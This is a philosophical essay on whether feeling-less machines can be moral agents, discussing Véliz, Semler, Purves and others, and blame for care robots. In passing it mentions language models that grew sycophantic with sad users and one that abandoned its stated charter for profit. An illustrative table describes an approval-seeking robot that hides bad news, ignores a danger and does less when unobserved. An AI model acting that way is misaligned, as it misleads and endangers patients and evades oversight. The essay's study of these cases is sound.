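In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considered the argument that robots cannot be moral because morality depends on emotions, and robots lack the consciousness and mental states that emotions require. On this argument, robots can at most follow rules. He thought such robots would be dangerous in the way psychopaths are. But he pointed out that people judge one another's emotions by appearances. A patient concludes from her nurse's face, voice and later conduct that the nurse is sorry, without asking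 for proof of consciousness. A robot that learned to give a convincing appearance of emotion might therefore be "quasi-moral", and people could accept it into their moral lives on much the same basis as they accept each other.

The comparison with psychopaths raises a problem for this proposal. Superficial charm is a trait of psychopathy, so people can't rely on a convincing appearance to tell the robot Coeckelbergh hopes for from the one he fears. He could reply that people usually see through a charmer eventually, but they do so by watching how he behaves. Remorse is good evidence among people only because it usually comes with a change in conduct, and developers can train a machine's expressions separately from its choices. The warm language models sounded like close friends and made more mistakes when users were sad. The appearance of emotion is therefore worth trusting only if something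 behind it guides behaviour, which leaves open whether that has to be a felt emotion.

A machine might judge well without feeling anything. Frank and Klincewicz compare two kinds of machine that could make moral judgements. If moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, a machine might detect them as a microscope detects bacteria, though people could check its answers only against their own considered judgements. If morality is a projection of human sentiment, as Hume thought, a machine could still predict people's moral judgements. But even an accurate prediction of what people would condemn gives a machine no reason to avoid doing it.

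### Véliz's moral zombies

Some philosophers think that a machine without feelings could not be a moral agent, however well it behaved. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people and behave exactly like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend without feeling joy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of the decisions they make.

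1. A moral agent must be able to govern herself by moral reasons and answer to others for her conduct.
2. To act for a moral reason, she must understand why it matters and care about it.
3. Nobody can understand or care about harm without having felt some pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

In Véliz's example, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is necessary, though it need not be identical to the other person's. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. On this view, Moor's explicit ethical agents would have to be full ethical agents too, and the Andersons' medicine robot would be neither.

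Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but thinks that anyone who says they do has to show it. Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, but language models now change their answers when users argue with them, sometimes too readily, and can refuse a request and cite a principle. Véliz could reply that nothing matters to the model, so it still isn't responding to reasons. Her argument would then rest almost entirely on the claim that understanding and caring about harm require feeling.

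*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) disputes that claim. Semler imagines a team building a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness, and asks where the robot would fall short. It could know that creatures in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects their choices and that causing it is bad. It could also pass a test of understanding that Semler takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why an act is wrong, restating it in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. Semler adds that people's own feelings often don't explain their moral understanding. Having been sad does not show someone what depression is like. Nobody knows what an octopus's pain is like, but people can understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

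However, all the people in these examples feel something, and Véliz requires only minimal feeling. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the reply is partly speculative. People born unable to feel physical pain would not settle whether moral understanding requires feeling, because they can still feel grief and fear.

An agent might need that minimum to know how much pain matters. Véliz says a machine's values can only be items on a list, perhaps each with a number. A woman who has burned her hand knows why burns should get a high number. But her burn is a poor guide to how much another person's nausea matters, and a robot could learn more from that person's choices, for instance that they would accept an extra day in hospital to avoid an hour of nausea. The robot doesn't need to have felt nausea to learn this, though somebody must have.

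Making a machine care is harder. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Semler replies that philosophers commonly define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any desire for it, and in this sense a robot could want a patient to be well. Semler suggests that such a robot might even have more desires about others' welfare than about its own, because satisfying its selfish desires would bring it no pleasure. That would depend on its design. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents looked after only themselves, although nobody had shown that they felt anything.

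Psychopathic people feel pleasure and pain, and Véliz accepts that sentience is not enough for moral agency. Moral agency also requires something that turns an agent's own feelings into concern for others. In her argument, she does not explain why a machine couldn't have that concern without the feelings.

She also has a more practical worry about behaviour. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer may have to use a substitute, such as not making people cry, and the robot then won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot will go wrong again in the next unforeseen case. This problem is real, but feeling can cause it too. A father who can't bear his daughter's crying may take her home unvaccinated. Both he and the robot need to understand what the injection is for.

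### Acting for the right reasons

A machine might behave impeccably and still be open to moral objection. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that moral judgement is not reducible to a list of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. The second applies even if the machine always picks the targets that a good soldier would pick.

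1. Whoever decides to kill someone ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as taking it to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines cannot have such attitudes.
4. Therefore there is a serious moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues allow that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for example if the machines were morally much better than human soldiers. They support the demand for right reasons with the case of a racist soldier who wants to kill members of a group he hates but kills only legitimate targets. Their other case is a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons at all. Most people would be uneasy about sending either soldier to war, even if he behaved correctly.

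The examples mix bad reasons with risk, though. An army has grounds to fear what the racist will do when no officer is watching. If it knew that he would spare every civilian, much of the unease would go, and the rest would concern his hatred, which a machine need not have. The sociopath is the closer comparison. But the demand for right reasons also implies, oddly, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept this but reply that the improvement might outweigh the objection. Their position is consistent, but it makes the machine's lack of reasons seem a minor fault beside the lives the machine could save.

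The claim that machines can't have the necessary attitudes is even weaker. As Semler points out, believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but a traveller acts on that belief when she packs her passport. Semler sees no grounds to deny that a robot acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that. And if morality can't be written down as rules, the obstacle is the programming method, not the lack of consciousness. Language models learn much of what they do from examples, so that objection doesn't rule them out.

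A machine's stated reasons don't show whether it acts on them, since the model that endorsed its charter went on to choose profit. Semler requires that an agent would act differently if the moral reasons were different. Builders could test for this by changing one fact at a time, as in these invented cases.

| What changes | A robot guided by the patient's welfare | A robot guided by signs of approval |
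|---|---|---|
| The patient smiles, but her chart shows a dangerous reading | Calls the doctor | Carries on with its round |
| The truth about her tests will upset her | Tells her gently | Reassures her |
| No supervisor will see the record | Behaves as before | May do less |
| She no longer needs help but enjoys the company | Goes to someone who needs it more | Stays |

A robot that passed many such tests might still feel nothing, but it would be tracking the considerations that make its acts right, unlike the nurse who acts out of fear of the inspector.

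### Thagard's objection from biochemistry

*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) summarises Paul Thagard's objection to Hinton's "maternal instincts". Thagard argues that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Machines can at best simulate caring, and in Boran's summary a simulation does not guarantee how a machine will behave once its incentives change.

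A functionalist would answer that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by its material. On this view, a mother's hormones matter because of what they help bring about. Her baby's cry takes over her attention, she learns which cry means hunger, and she gets up at three in the morning when she would rather sleep. If another mechanism did all this in a machine, the functionalist would see no reason to call the result a mere simulation of care.

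No one has shown that an existing machine meets this standard. A partner's hunger affects how homeostatic agents learn and choose, and the emotion patterns inside Claude can change its behavior. But those patterns mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text, whereas a mother's concern for her baby lasts all night, even while she thinks about other things.

The point about incentives is the stronger part of the objection. The charter experiment gives it some support, because a few contrary examples changed what the model chose. But human chemistry does not guarantee care either, since some parents with ordinary hormones neglect their children. People have seen far more of how parents behave under pressure than of how machines do. This is a good reason to trust machines less for now, but it does not show that only biochemistry could make care dependable.

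On a stronger version of functionalism, a machine with all the right functional states would also have feelings. Semler's argument needs only the weaker claim that those states are enough for moral agency. If the stronger version is true, zombies are impossible, and builders who copied the whole functional role of care might create a sentient machine without meaning to.

### Does empathy need a vulnerable body?

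Damasio and the roboticists who follow him connect feeling with a body that can come to harm. Lim and Yalçin add that the way a robot acquires its responses may matter too. They compare authentic empathy to a theme park castle, which is more convincing if skilled artisans build it with eighteenth-century techniques than if it just has the right towers. A robot that shows a sad face whenever its battery is low has only the outward appearance of empathy. Leonardo, a robot from Cynthia Breazeal's group, came closer to the way people acquire emotional responses when it learned from their tone of voice that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good.

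A history like Leonardo's may make a robot's feelings more believable, but it is less clear that moral competence depends on such a history. At least if empathy does not have to be felt, the vulnerable "body" needed even for affective empathy can be a variable in a program, like the energy level of Yoshida and Man's agents. Empathic concern requires less, because an agent can give weight to another's need without having any needs of its own.

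Unlike a carer, a purely textual system would read "I'm fine" without hearing that the patient answered too quickly. It would also have no battery or motor to protect, and it could not link the word "nausea" to any bad state it had been in. The lack of perception probably harms its competence most, though a camera and a microphone could supply some of what is missing. For the rest, the system has to rely on what people with bodies have written. Semler discusses a similar case, in which a blind woman has a device that identifies colours. She can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even why, without ever having seen it. But much of what a nurse knows, such as how firmly to hold a frightened man's arm, is rarely written down.

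Vulnerability may also affect how people treat a robot. In *Artificial companions*, Coeckelbergh argues that a robot can become a companion only if people can feel empathy for it, and that this requires the robot to mirror human vulnerabilities. He acknowledges that a robot built to seem vulnerable may deceive its users.

### Saying "I'm worried about you"

Among people, showing an emotion one doesn't have can be manipulative, and the social theorist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines that do it. But users like it, which gives designers a reason to build such machines. Lim and Yalçin describe a controlled study of a virtual counsellor for people changing their health habits, in which participants strongly preferred the version with empathic expressions to a neutral version or plain text. In another study, people who played a game against an agent called MAX found it odd when MAX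 cheered for their victories, but an unemotional version irritated them most.

People put on feelings too. A nurse at the end of a long shift may sound more cheerful than she is, and most patients know this and don't mind. The harm depends on what the listener concludes. If a care robot tells a patient "I'm worried about you", she may conclude that it will act to protect her and that it feels anxious about her. The first conclusion could be true of a robot that feels nothing, and it matters more to her safety. A designer could avoid most of the deception by having the robot say "That reading isn't safe, so I've asked the doctor to come today." This would not help a patient with dementia who believes that the robot loves her, whatever it says.

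### Blame, punishment and machines that could suffer

If the robot hides the patient's tablet in her jam, her daughter will want someone to answer for it. Véliz thinks the robot should never be held responsible. Locking it in a cell would be only for show, since losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. Worse, blaming the robot would let the people who designed, bought and supervised it avoid their share of the blame, and would encourage them to be careless.

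Semler thinks that a machine without feelings could in principle be responsible, but accepts that theories of responsibility built around emotions will disagree. Semler's example is a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation, and the question is how its lack of feeling makes it any less responsible. A care robot, unlike a care home, also has nothing to pay compensation with.

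Véliz's warning about careless designers is a reason not to hold machines solely responsible. It does not show that machines could never be responsible, because blaming one party need not reduce another's blame. A hospital can be at fault for hiring an untrained nurse, and the nurse can also be at fault for what she did. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take a middle position, that a machine can be accountable as the source of a harm without being responsible for it. Véliz rejects this because she thinks identifying a moral agent already means evaluating it. The distinction is still useful in a care home, where staff need to find and correct the machine that hid the tablet whether or not anyone can blame it.

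Blame can change wrongdoers' behavior as well as make them suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to interpret human blame and respond to it, because they will sometimes make mistakes. Similarly, a care robot that hides a woman's tablets could take her daughter's anger as evidence that it had wronged the woman, and stop hiding them. It could do this without feelings, which it would need only for the part of punishment meant to make it suffer.

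Building such a machine would raise the moral problem that Lim and Yalçin warn about, and the problem could multiply. They note that robots can build on one another's learning. If one robot learned from painful falls, later robots could start from a copy of its training and avoid the falls. But if the copies could feel pain too, a company that sold ten thousand of them would have to consider the suffering of ten thousand beings. A moral agent without consciousness might not raise this problem, since Semler allows that it could owe duties to others even though nobody could wrong it.

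Builders don't know which functional states, if any, come with feeling, so they have a reason to prefer designs that need fewer of the states that might. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents help only after their own internal state worsens, whereas Albarracin and colleagues' agents take the partner's payoff into account directly. If both designs protected patients equally well, the risk of creating suffering would favour a robot that gives weight to a patient's welfare over one that shares the patient's distress.
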